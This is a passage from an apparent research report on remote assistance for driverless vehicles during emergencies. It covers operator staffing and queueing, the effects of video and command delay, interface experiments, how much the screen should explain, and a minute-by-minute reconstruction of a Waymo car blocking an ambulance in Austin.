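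Daw and colleagues modelled a different source of groups, the bundle of simulated scenes that a single car would send to many operators under the early-asking scheme. The mathematics is the same whatever causes the requests to arrive together, and the paper lists disasters among its other applications. With an average handling time of one minute and a one-in-a-thousand limit on overload, they found that staffing rises less than proportionally with the amount of driving. Los Angeles has about 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times the operators. Doubling the group size, however, doubles the staff required. They also proved that a centre will always employ too few people if it treats groups as merely a higher rate of single requests.

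Goodall's test of a sudden disaster does not account for the possibility that vehicles may need help more often in an emergency. It adds a million vehicles to the roads at the busiest hour, to represent people fleeing a terrorist attack. On the night shift, 57 per cent of requests then have to wait, with an average delay of eight seconds. By day, 16 per cent wait and the average is under a second. These results are reassuring only because Goodall assumes that each vehicle still requests help once every 397 hours, the normal rate. The extra vehicles add 4 to 6 per cent to the national total, so requests rise only slightly.

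A later paper, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024), examines the opposite extreme, in which the authorities close a city's roads and all its vehicles need a remote operator's help at once. Boston would have about 147,000 vehicles on the road, compared with 19,072 operators in the entire country. That total covers every shift, and fewer than 6,000 would be working at any one time. Even if all 19,072 were working and served only Boston, at five minutes per vehicle the last one would wait 40 minutes for help. No company would employ enough people to remove that delay, so very large events require either vehicles that can manage without asking for help or a way to help many vehicles at once.

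### What a priority queue can mend

A centre can also change the order in which it answers requests. Suppose 20 of the 1,600 cars in the illustrative burst are blocking responders, and the centre knows which ones. If it moves their requests to the front, an agent will come free for each within 30 seconds, and all 20 will have answers within a minute. In random order, these cars would wait five and a half minutes on average, and one of them could easily wait ten. Moving them to the front makes the other cars wait at most 30 seconds longer.

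Prioritizing requests adds no capacity. If every request takes equally long to handle, reordering them changes which cars wait longer but not the average wait. This helps when a few cars matter far more than the rest, but not when most requests are urgent, as might happen when emergency vehicles fill a whole district. The ranking also has to change as events unfold, because a car parked harmlessly at the start of its wait can become an obstruction as soon as a fire engine turns into the street.

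Deciding which cars to move up the queue is harder. Peng and colleagues built a language model that reads short messages from each vehicle and scores how urgently it needs an operator, from 0 to 10. A score of 10 means an immediate safety problem, and 5 means that the car's plan is safe but inefficient. A taxi stopped in front of an ambulance would probably score about 5, because it is in no danger of hitting anything. The scale measures risk from the car's own movement, which suits ordinary driving but not an emergency scene. The model took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, a short delay if it moved the right car forward by several minutes.

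A better score would need some sign of who is being held up, such as a siren, flashing lights behind the car or a call from the crew. A car that has detected the siren can include that in its request, so the request can be moved to the front of the queue. But if the car has mistaken the ambulance for ordinary traffic, it may send a request with only routine priority, or no request at all.

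## Experiments on video delay and ways of giving commands

The 30-second handling time in the queue calculations was invented, and experiments could replace it with a measured one. Researchers have studied remote operation using simulators, video clips and real vehicles, but most of these studies measured how accurately people steered or how hard they found the work. Hardly any measured how long an operator needs to look at an unfamiliar street and send a stopped car a usable response.

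### Steering with a delay

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten volunteers, with an average age of 23, to steer a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick as quickly and accurately as they could. Each person drove with six delays, from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. The researchers measured the robot's average speed and how far it strayed sideways from the ideal path, and used an electrode cap to record the volunteers' brain activity.

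People drove more slowly and less accurately as the delay grew. Speed and accuracy both showed their first statistically significant drop when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Speed did not fall significantly further between 400 and 500 milliseconds, which the researchers take to mean that people had stopped compensating by slowing down. Brain signals linked to mental effort changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so people may work harder before their driving visibly suffers.

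The threshold is uncertain because it comes from comparing neighbouring delays. A gradual decline in driving performance between 0 and 200 milliseconds could have gone undetected, especially with only ten people. Chen and colleagues also don't report the order in which each person drove the six conditions, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. They suggest a maximum allowable delay of 400 milliseconds, which seems inconsistent with their finding that driving had already deteriorated by 300.

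The experiment delayed the commands but not the video. Someone steering is affected by the total time between moving the joystick and seeing the robot respond, so the same delay split between video and commands should have much the same effect. The threshold is therefore best compared with round-trip latency. Waymo's median round trip is about 300 milliseconds from its American centres and 500 from the Philippines. Waymo's agents don't steer, but if they did, the delay from the American centres would be near the threshold and the delay from the Philippines well above it. Tesla's agents sometimes steer, but Tesla has published no latency figure.

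The simulated robot differed from a car in ways that affect the delay threshold. The simulation used a kinematic model, which describes movement but not forces, so the robot had none of a car's inertia. It also had no traffic around it. The finding that delay makes people slower and less accurate very likely holds for cars. The exact threshold probably shifts with speed, since a faster car covers more ground during the same delay.

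Real vehicles also add delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared the steering commands sent to a remotely driven vehicle with the movement of its wheels over about 250 seconds of driving. The lag was usually small but reached 750 milliseconds. It depends largely on the vehicle's control system and steering mechanism, so a car can turn late even with an excellent data link. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which a car travels about four metres in 750 milliseconds. They based that limit on their judgement of the recordings and did not test when drivers failed at higher speeds. Tesla's cap of 10 mph (16 km/h) is below the limit.

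*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote drivers coped better with a small, steady delay than with one that varied a lot. A driver can presumably learn to turn the wheel a little early if the delay is always the same.

If an ambulance is waiting behind a stopped taxi, these delays would probably make the remote driver move the taxi slowly. Chen's volunteers slowed down to keep control, and a remote driver edging a car past a fire engine would have good reason to do the same.

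### Drawing a path or choosing one

In remote assistance, the operator has to tell the car where to go but does not steer it continuously. *Introducing ROADS* compared three ways of giving these instructions. The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote operation. Using a single monitor, a mouse and a keyboard, they guided cars through simulated motorway roadworks that the cars' software could not or was not allowed to handle alone.

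With trajectory guidance, the operator holds down a mouse button and draws the path. With waypoint guidance, the operator clicks a series of points and the software joins them. With path planning, the software proposes up to three paths and the operator picks one. In each case the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions, but it followed any path it received without checking that the path led out of the roadworks.

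Each participant tried every method with one, two, three and four cars needing help at the same time. They had 120 seconds to get all the cars through a 600-metre stretch. The researchers deliberately left out latency. The table gives the averages for each method.

| | Choosing a path | Clicking waypoints | Drawing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs per car at the starting zoom | 3 | 7 | 10 |
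| Workload, 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, 0–100 (higher is better) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Distance from lane centre, added up over time | 290 | 471 | 570 |
| Distance from lane centre, adjusted for progress | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Choosing a path gave the best result in every row of the table. Participants also missed the most requests when drawing, and the gap widened sharply with four cars. Regardless of the number of cars, requests went unattended for the shortest time when operators chose paths and the longest when they drew them. This unattended time is the study's closest measure of response time, because the researchers published no figures for how long requests took to resolve.

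Much of drawing's disadvantage compared with clicking seems to come from its slowness, although participants also complained that it was imprecise. The first of the two lane measurements adds up each active car's distance from the centre of its lane ten times a second, so the total grows if a car takes longer to get through. The second adjusts for how far the car has progressed, and on that measure drawing and clicking were about equal.

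Average workload rose with the number of simultaneous requests, from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. The researchers nevertheless suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate, and they narrow the range further because, they say, participants were most satisfied with two. They appear to have misread their own scale. Lower scores mean greater satisfaction, and the score was −0.86 with one request and 0.47 with two, so participants preferred handling one. The same mistake probably explains why the abstract reports "lower satisfaction" for path planning, which had the most favourable score of the three methods.

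Newcastle University (2024) similarly reported that distraction and multitasking slowed people's responses and impaired their decisions in remote driving. Assigning several stopped cars to one operator would require fewer staff, but it seems unwise during an emergency.

Eye tracking showed that ROADS participants with several requests open spent slightly over 60 per cent of the time looking at the car they were guiding and about 30 per cent looking at a second car they had placed at the side of the screen. They barely looked at the list of waiting requests. If operators in a real centre behave the same way, moving a car that is blocking an ambulance to the top of the list may achieve little until the current session ends. One participant suggested that the main view should switch automatically to the most urgent case after a short warning, which sounds worth testing.

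The success of path planning also depended on the generous assumption that at least one of the software's proposals would always be good. At an emergency scene, a car that has misclassified a fire engine as queuing traffic may offer only paths that make sense in a queue. The researchers recommend path planning as the default with waypoints as a fallback, which seems right. But they did not measure how long an operator would take to realise that every suggestion was wrong and switch methods, and that time could account for much of the delay in an emergency.

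### Giving short commands

*Guiding, not Driving* extends the idea of choosing from a menu. Its tablet interface offers buttons such as "Bypass from Left", "Reroute" and "Progress Slowly". The software shows the commands that fit the problem it has recognised and keeps the rest on a separate tab. The operator presses a button, answers any follow-up question, and leaves the detailed driving to the ADS. The operator can also plot a route point by point on a map.

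Fourteen people evaluated the design in video calls of about 90 minutes. Twelve had extensive experience of operating unmanned ground vehicles, most of them in the army, and the other two had helped develop such systems. They clicked through a mock-up of 175 screens covering obstacles on the road, a busy junction, and police blocking the way. In the police scenario, the interface could circle the police vehicles in red to show the operator why the car had stopped.

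All but one participant thought that guiding a car by commands was realistic and desirable. They rated overall usability at 2.8 on a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst, almost the same as the benchmark from earlier studies of other systems. They rated the quality of the information at 3.5, somewhat worse than its benchmark of 3.0. One participant guessed that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would need manual driving. At the busy junction, four preferred a steering wheel and pedals so that they could change an action the instant something happened.

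Several participants couldn't tell whether "Progress Slowly" would make the car move a fixed distance and stop or keep creeping forward. This would be a serious fault with an ambulance behind the car, because an operator who expected the car to clear the lane might find that it had moved only a metre. One participant objected that plotting a route meant trying to "create something static in a dynamic world". At an emergency scene, the gap an operator has drawn a path through may close before the car gets there.

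The mock-up could not show whether commands save time. Pressing a button is quicker than steering, but the researchers point out that the operator must then watch until the car has finished the manoeuvre. If so, the operator's handling time includes the execution stage, and the next car in the queue has to wait longer. The queue would be shorter if the operator could safely turn to another car while the first one moved, but the researchers leave open whether that is possible.

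The design also depends on the software usually identifying why the car has stopped. When it doesn't, the menu may offer the wrong commands, and the operator has to search the full list. The researchers suggest that getting past an ambulance in a traffic jam may require something more flexible than a preset command.

### Adding a view from above

Distances are hard to judge from camera pictures, which matters when a car has to squeeze past a fire engine. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, tested whether a bird's-eye view helps. Their 18 participants, mostly university students, drove a real car-sized vehicle by remote control around a course in a car park. They had to park between cones, make a tight turn, weave through a chicane and stop at a line. Only five reported relevant experience of remote operation.

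Everyone completed the course once with each of three displays. One showed only camera pictures. Another showed only LiDAR, a laser scanner's measurements of the surroundings, as a cloud of points seen from above and behind the vehicle. The third showed the front camera's video beside a top-down LiDAR view.

| Average result | Cameras only | LiDAR only | Camera and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the course | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
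| Collisions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Workload, 0–100 (lower is better) | 43 | 48 | 35 |
| Usability, 0–100 (higher is better) | 65 | 51 | 78 |

Kuczma and colleagues found that participants were significantly faster with the combined display than with LiDAR alone. In their abstract, they also call it significantly faster than cameras alone, but that five-second difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The number of collisions did not differ significantly between displays. Participants rated the combined display as significantly more usable than cameras alone. Their workload was also lower with it, but the difference was significant only in comparison with LiDAR alone.

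The combined view thus seems more comfortable than video, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes operators faster or safer. The drivers stopped closer to the line with both LiDAR displays, which is plausible because those displays show where the vehicle's front end is, but the researchers report no significant difference on that measure either. About 8.5 per cent of the data were missing, and the researchers removed another 7.4 per cent as outliers, which is a lot for a study of 18 people. The video link added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, so the drivers had a far better connection than most operators would have over a mobile network.

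An earlier online experiment with 150 people found that a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to notice. Those participants only watched, and Kuczma and colleagues argue that actively driving makes different demands. Both findings could be right. At an emergency scene, an operator first has to notice a firefighter waving and then guide the car past a hose with little room to spare. A view from above should help more with the hose than with the firefighter, because hand signals are hard to read in a cloud of laser points.

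Keeping the video beside the fused view may not be enough to prevent that problem. One of the experts who evaluated *Guiding, not Driving* had worked on a similar view and said that its users stopped looking at the cameras altogether. Separate experiments address whether further explanation on the screen would help or distract users.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

An operator who joins a session without prior context needs time to build situation awareness. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* brings together estimates from earlier research. People need about 7 to 12 seconds to grasp the layout of the traffic, while their judgement of other vehicles' relative speeds is still improving at 20 seconds. They need around 8 seconds to spot hazards and around 12 to feel safe taking over. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) similarly cite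 research estimating that a visually distracted driver needs about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

These numbers need to be interpreted carefully because most research of this kind has studied drivers taking back control of the car they are sitting in. Mutzenich and colleagues noted in 2021 that studies of situation awareness in automated driving had not yet covered remote operators. A remote operator has a harder task. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains that the operator perceives the street through sensors, a data link and a screen, and acts through a similar chain. It also cites work from 2001 in which people watching remote video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

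The estimates are probably low for remote driving, but they could be too high for remote assistance, depending on what the operator has to decide. An operator can confirm that a lane is closed without knowing the speed of every vehicle nearby, but might need that information to choose a way out past moving fire engines.

Even 7 seconds is 14 times as long as Waymo's median round trip to its overseas centres. If an operator takes 8 to 20 seconds to understand a scene, the 30 seconds assumed in the queue calculations leaves 10 to 22 seconds to decide and enter a command. Thirty seconds in total is believable for a simple problem but may be too little for a confusing one. It also fits Waymo's claim that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average, provided most requests are easy.

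The study by Mutzenich and colleagues suggests why a single figure is hard to give. When participants described the driving clips, they tended to mix what was happening with what might happen next, rather than finish understanding the scene before predicting. Researchers therefore have no obvious point at which to stop timing, and the measured time depends on whether participants must count the cars, find the danger or choose a path.

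### What experience changes

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied when people decide that a robot needs help. Their 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recording and could step in once, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

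Novices stepped in earliest, usually as soon as the robot stalled or came up against a wall. The other two groups waited until the robot was closer to being truly stuck, and their help was more useful. After a novice intervened, the robot did not cover significantly more ground than it would have alone. Experienced participants were better at pointing the robot away from the trap. In one of the four tunnels, though, the robot did best without help.

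Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their ability. Among the 19 who answered the question, novices rated their confidence at an average of 7.0 out of 10, the experienced group at 6.8, and those in between at only 4.2.

Waiting worked in the tunnels because a robot that freed itself lost only a little time. When a car is in front of an ambulance, every second spent waiting for the software to resolve the problem adds to the clearance time. Waymo's agents regularly see the ADS resolve its own requests before they reply, so they could learn to wait too. An emergency team made up of the most experienced agents should therefore give better instructions but may not step in sooner. The study cannot settle this, because it had only five experienced participants and used a robot in an empty tunnel.

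*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions on Las Vegas streets when a safety driver in the vehicle had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. The problems included braking late for traffic signs and reacting impatiently to other road users. They were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience, which suggests that practice helps. The researchers call for targeted training, lower latency and better physical feedback, which is limited in remote driving.

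Most of Jiang's participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help explicitly, as Waymo's cars do. Experienced participants were more willing to step in unprompted, but that helps little if the operator isn't watching the car.

### The missing emergency

None of these experiments shows how quickly a trained operator can clear a car from the path of an ambulance. The groups were small, often ten to thirty people, and many participants were in their twenties. *Guiding, not Driving* recruited people who had done similar work but gave them static screens and recorded no times or errors. *Introducing ROADS* and the study by Kuczma and colleagues measured performance, but mostly with beginners.

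The scenes were also much tidier than an emergency. The ROADS motorway had traffic and roadworks but no workers directing cars. Kuczma's course had cones and parked vehicles. Mutzenich and colleagues note that a remote person could easily interpret a contractor's hand signals, for example, while a car could not, but their clips showed ordinary driving. They also removed the sound, because a pilot study had shown that road noise gave people extra clues, such as the car's speed, and because some participants might not have had audio switched on. The study therefore can't show whether hearing a siren helps an operator understand the scene sooner.

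*Guiding, not Driving* included a scenario in which police blocked the road, but participants saw it in still images and could not judge how fast other vehicles were moving. There was also no officer shouting at the car and no dispatcher on the telephone. A useful test would play working operators recordings of real emergency scenes, with sound, at unpredictable moments during an ordinary shift. It would record how long they took to answer and whether their answer would have cleared the way.

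## Experiments on how much the screen should explain

Operators need several seconds to understand an unfamiliar street, and the screen's design can lengthen or shorten that time. A screen that explains more gives the operator more to read, but it can also spare them a search through the video or prevent a wrong answer that takes minutes to correct. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes the same tradeoff in terms of workload. Explaining the cause of an abnormal road condition saves people from guessing, but long descriptions and complicated animations take effort to process.

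### Three versions of one screen

Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped behind a parked fire engine. The ADS plans to pass on the left but has not detected a hose lying across the road there. It sends an operator the question "Is it clear to pass the parked vehicle?"

The simplest screen shows that question and two buttons above the ordinary camera feeds. It takes only a moment to read, but the operator has to work out which vehicle the question refers to and which camera shows it.

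A second version enlarges the front camera view and outlines the fire engine. The operator finds it at once, but could miss an ambulance coming up behind, which only the rear camera shows.

The fullest version outlines every object the ADS has detected, draws the planned path and shows a confidence level, such as 90 per cent. It gives the operator the most to read, but it is the only version in which an attentive operator can see that the path crosses a hose with no outline around it.

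Waymo's published screen, which shows video beside a graphic of detected objects, falls between the second and third versions. In all three versions, an operator who realises that the real problem is the ambulance behind has no button to report it, so extra detail can't fully make up for a badly chosen question.

### What experts asked for and what users tried

Wolf and Diermeyer collected 57 items that a remote operator's screen could show, from tyre pressure to explanations of the ADS's behaviour. Four of their nine experts rated the items for remote assistance and five rated them for remote driving, on a scale of 0 (irrelevant), 1 (nice to have) and 2 (necessary). The table gives average scores for two phases, the handover to the operator and the time the operator is helping.

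| Item | Assistance, handover | Assistance, helping | Driving, handover | Driving, helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Car's predicted path | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Outlined obstacles | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Outside sound | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Confidence score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Explanation from the ADS | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

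During remote assistance, the experts wanted to see the path and the obstacles but had little use for a confidence score or an explanation. During remote driving, they valued the score and the explanation in the handover, but much less once the operator was steering. Each group had only four or five people, so a single expert could shift an average noticeably. The experts also rated only permanent displays, so they might still have welcomed a brief warning that the ADS was unsure.

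Wolf and Diermeyer then built a prototype for remote assistance from the items that averaged at least 1, a cutoff that excluded confidence scores and explanations. To keep the road visible, the prototype placed the vehicle data over the car's bonnet and most other items along the top of the picture. Thirty-six people, with an average age of 26, guided a car about 50 metres through a series of photographs by clicking on the road. They first used a version that always displayed every item, then one that displayed fewer items while the car was driving itself.

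With the second version, average completion time fell from 77 to 65 seconds, and usability rose from 68.5 to 76.6 out of 100. But everyone used the versions in the same order on the same route, so practice could explain both results, as the researchers acknowledge. The two versions also looked the same while people were guiding the car, so it is unlikely that a less cluttered screen sped them up. A third of the participants saw no difference between the versions.

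These users rated outside sound at 0.64, far below the experts' 1.50. Outside sound was not useful in the prototype, but a real operator might hear a siren before seeing the ambulance, so the experts' rating seems the better guide for emergencies.

Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues tested a much shorter summary in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025). They analysed results from 14 people who searched a mock disaster site with a robot that they could control directly or leave to drive itself. In one of two five-minute runs, the screen also showed scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity, radiation and interference with the robot's laser scanner. Participants compared pairs of 3D shapes throughout both runs, to simulate the other demands on an operator's attention.

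With the scores on screen, people changed the robot's driving mode sooner after the situation changed, and they reported a lower workload. They did not find significantly more victims or complete the route significantly more often. The evidence for the faster reaction is weak (p = 0.04), because the researchers tested 12 measures without correcting for multiple comparisons. A warning sound also played each time a score rose, so the sound may have influenced the results more than the numbers did. It also delayed some people, who waited for the three-second sound to finish before acting.

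### Accuracy

Most controlled research on how much a screen should explain has studied supervised machines other than driverless vehicles. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. In six, people responded to proposals from the software, much as a remote operator approves a path suggested by a stopped car. In three experiments, people judged such proposals more accurately when the screen explained more. Only four of the 17 used participants with relevant expertise, and in the two on self-driving cars, participants only had to watch.

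Later work at the University of Western Australia shows which mistakes the extra information prevents. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A decision aid recommended one of the vehicles and was wrong a quarter of the time. The basic screen showed how much weight the aid gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller screen also showed how the aid calculated each vehicle's scores, so a student could spot a hazard the aid had missed.

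With the fuller screen, students accepted correct advice about 91 per cent of the time, up from 86. They rejected wrong advice 73 per cent of the time, almost unchanged from 72. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments by the same group and found the same pattern, along with a stronger tendency to agree with the aid. All six used the same or a very similar task, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks. In one experiment in the earlier review, people also became better at rejecting wrong proposals.

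An operator who rejects a good path keeps a stopped car in place for longer, while one who accepts a bad path may send it over a hose. If the Australian results carry over, a fuller screen would mostly keep operators from rejecting good paths.

The aid's reliability also seems to matter. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a fuller display helped people catch wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. Remote operators may therefore find it hardest to catch the errors of an ADS that is nearly always right.

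### How a prompt's framing affects the answer

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a label saying that the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Advice labelled "highly confident" was right 90 per cent of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60 per cent of the time. Overall, students with the labels did no better than students without them. Those with labels rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident" but only 64 per cent of wrong advice labelled "highly confident", which suggests that even accurate labels can make a rare, confident mistake harder to catch.

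A recommendation can have a similar but smaller effect. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the same kind of task with and without recommended answers. Students with extra information on the screen also had to judge whether it was accurate, and they were right 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one. The recommendations still raised the accuracy of these students' choices from 85 to 89 per cent, and the extra information improved choices only when a recommendation also appeared.

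A prompt to a remote operator can likewise steer the answer by naming one possibility or wording it confidently. The experiments tested labels and recommendations rather than the wording of questions, so the comparison is indirect. Steering also can't explain every wrong answer, since the agent who replied "No" to the school-bus prompt did not simply agree with its suggestion.

### Decision time

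Extra information made people faster in one of these experiments and slower in another. In the 2024 experiment, correct decisions took 10.7 seconds with the fuller screen and 11.7 with the basic one. Gegoff and colleagues compared three displays and found the opposite:

| Display | Time for a correct decision | Workload, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 14.2 s | 51 |
| Final scores for each vehicle | 19.9 s | 59 |
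| Final scores and how the aid calculated them | 15.7 s | 53 |

One likely reason for the conflict is that Gegoff's students had to report whether the extra information was accurate, which gave them a reason to study it closely. They also had 60 seconds for each decision, compared with 25 in the earlier experiment. Neither study's averages include the time people spent on wrong decisions.

The fullest display showed more information than the middle one, but students took about four seconds less to use it. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to its simple symbols. When the display showed only a final score, students had to redo the calculation to check it, whereas the fullest display let them see at a glance whether the aid had left out a hazard marked on the map.

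The experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues conflict in the same way. With more transparency, responses were faster in three experiments, no different in one and slower in one. Practice may explain some of the variation. In the second experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the fuller display saved no time in the first block of 50 missions but did save time in the last. A new operator might therefore have more to read without saving any time.

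### Workload

Fuller screens generally did not increase the workload people reported. Workload rose in only two of the experiments in the review, and in one of those the researchers blamed the amount of text. In most of the others, it stayed the same or fell. In the 2024 experiment, it fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10. Gegoff's middle display was more demanding than the fullest one, so workload followed decision time more closely than the amount of information.

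The 2025 experiments let 161 people call up a fuller display when they wanted it, which they did on 41 per cent of missions. In the experiment that collected difficulty ratings, they chose it mainly for missions they considered hard. Participants were no more accurate when they chose the display than when the researchers fixed it, and around a fifth never chose the fuller version.

### Time pressure and high stakes

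In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's advice. With 12 seconds, people caught fewer of the aid's mistakes, and a display that explained more did not make up for the lost time. People can need 12 seconds just to grasp the layout of traffic, so a remote operator with the same limit might have little time left to check anything. Waymo judges its agents partly on handling time, which could create similar pressure if its targets are tight.

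High stakes may encourage people to check more. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), people verified advice more often and rejected wrong advice more often when more money was at stake. Greater transparency made them verify less often, without making them more accurate. A similar incentive in the first of the 2025 experiments had no effect on accuracy, so it would be unwise to rely on operators being more careful when they see a fire engine.

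### A break-even calculation

If only time matters, extra information is worth showing when it saves more time on errors than it adds in reading. Let $e_1$ be the error rate without it, $e_2$ the error rate with it, and $C$ the time needed to undo an error. The information pays if the reading time it adds, $t$, satisfies

$$t < (e_1 - e_2)\,C$$

Suppose extra information on the screen cuts errors from 10 to 4 per cent of requests, and each error takes 120 seconds to undo. The information then saves an average of 0.06 × 120 = 7.2 seconds per request, so it is worth showing if it adds less than that to the response time. If an error means waiting ten minutes for roadside staff, the limit rises to 36 seconds.

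Results from Gegoff and colleagues can replace some of these invented numbers. Among students who received recommendations, the published averages imply that extra information added nearly three seconds per decision and prevented about five errors in every hundred decisions, so it would save time overall only if undoing an error took more than about a minute. In the 2024 experiment, participants were both faster and more accurate with the fuller screen, so it would save time however quickly an error could be undone.

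The limit may be lower during a burst of requests, when waits depend on how long each request occupies an operator. If undoing an error takes 120 seconds but occupies an operator for only 30 of them, the information saves 1.8 seconds of operator time per request. A screen that adds five seconds would then save time for the average car on an ordinary day but lengthen the queue in a blackout. In the earlier example of 1,600 simultaneous requests, the last car would wait over a minute longer.

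The formula fails when an error can injure someone, because nobody can undo an injury in 120 seconds. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand injures a person and the extra information adds 10 seconds, which is above the 7.2-second limit. Over a million requests, the fuller screen would add a net 780 hours of waiting and prevent 60 injuries, or 13 hours for each injury prevented. Under the formula, the fuller screen would not be used, even though preventing an injury is well worth 13 hours of delay spread over many cars.

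That estimate assumes the extra information prevents dangerous errors as often as harmless ones, which the Australian experiments suggest may not be true. If the fall from 10 to 4 per cent came entirely from operators accepting more good paths, the screen would save time but might not prevent any injuries. Delay can also cause harm when the car is blocking an ambulance. A company therefore needs to count separately how often operators wrongly move a car and how often they wrongly leave it standing, and to record whether emergency responders were waiting.

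### What to show and when

The content and placement of the information probably matter more than the amount. In experiments covered by van de Merwe and colleagues, licensed nuclear operators responded faster to faults and reported a lower workload when the screen showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned. Their situation awareness improved when messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. Separate displays for automation that ran the whole plant brought no clear benefit, and operators noticed fewer deviations when using them. The type of automation also differed, so placement may not fully explain the results. In another experiment, adding "in order to avoid a collision" to a robot's message about an obstacle did not improve people's situation awareness, presumably because they could work that out for themselves.

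Showing more information therefore slows operators in some designs but not all. For a stopped car, the evidence favours starting with a neutrally worded question and the relevant camera view, plus the rear view if there is any sign of an emergency vehicle. The planned path and the outlines of detected objects are most useful when the operator is about to approve a movement, since a missing outline around a hose matters then. The case for a permanent confidence score is the weakest. The experts rated it below "nice to have" for remote assistance, and accurate confidence labels did not improve the students' decisions.

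## Single emergencies, minute by minute

A better screen can't shorten the delay before an operator starts looking at it. In several emergencies in 2025 and 2026, much of the measured delay passed while police officers or firefighters tried to get a stopped Waymo to respond, or to get into it themselves. We can reconstruct these cases fairly closely from video, public testimony and one federal investigation, but the companies hold the logs that would fill the gaps.

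### Nueces Street, Austin, 1 March 2026

The first emergency call about a shooting at a bar on West Sixth Street came at 1:58 am, according to The Austin Chronicle. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, later told council members that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the call and blocked an ambulance. The car was on its way to collect a passenger. The Dallas Express reported Waymo's account that the car had detected a road blockage and begun a U-turn, then yielded when an ambulance appeared partway through.

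If Waymo's account is right, the software detected the ambulance and yielded by stopping halfway through a U-turn, which left the car blocking the street. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that the car inched forward without clearing the way.

Most of the timing comes from a bystander's video that runs nearly two minutes. The table combines Axios' reading of the video with the total Waymo gave.

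| Part of the episode | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Car across the street before an officer arrives | at least 30 s | Video |
| Officer contacts Waymo and gets into the front seat | about 30 s | Video |
| Officer disengages the ADS and drives to a parking garage | nearly 1 min | Video |
| Whole episode | under 3 min | Waymo |

The officer reached Waymo by scanning a QR code on the side of the car, as the company's guide for responders instructs. The Texas Tribune also worked from the video and found that he cleared the road within a minute and a half of arriving, which agrees with the table. The measured parts add up to about two minutes, so as much as a minute of Waymo's total may have passed before the recording began.

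Disengaging the ADS and driving away was the longest measured part. Some of that minute was harmless, because the street was clear as soon as the car left it and the officer still had to reach the garage. The 30 seconds or more before he arrived are more troubling, because nobody at Waymo got the car out of the way and the company's public statements don't explain why. The car may not have requested help, its request may have been waiting for an agent, or an agent may have sent advice that the car could not carry out. These faults look the same on a bystander's video. Waymo gave city and state officials a confidential account of the event, so those officials may know which it was.

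Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless vehicles, told Axios that people are good at muddling through new and uncertain situations, where machine learning is at its worst. That fairly describes what the video shows, though it doesn't identify the fault either.

The ambulance took another route rather than wait for the officer to finish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the blockage at about a minute, while Matthew Turnage, who had apparently ordered the car, spoke of "a couple of minutes" in an interview quoted in The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. The figures may differ because one count stops when the ambulance left and the other when the car did. The total delay for the patients was the wait plus any time added by the detour, but officials did not give the detour's length in their published remarks.

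### Sixth and Guadalupe

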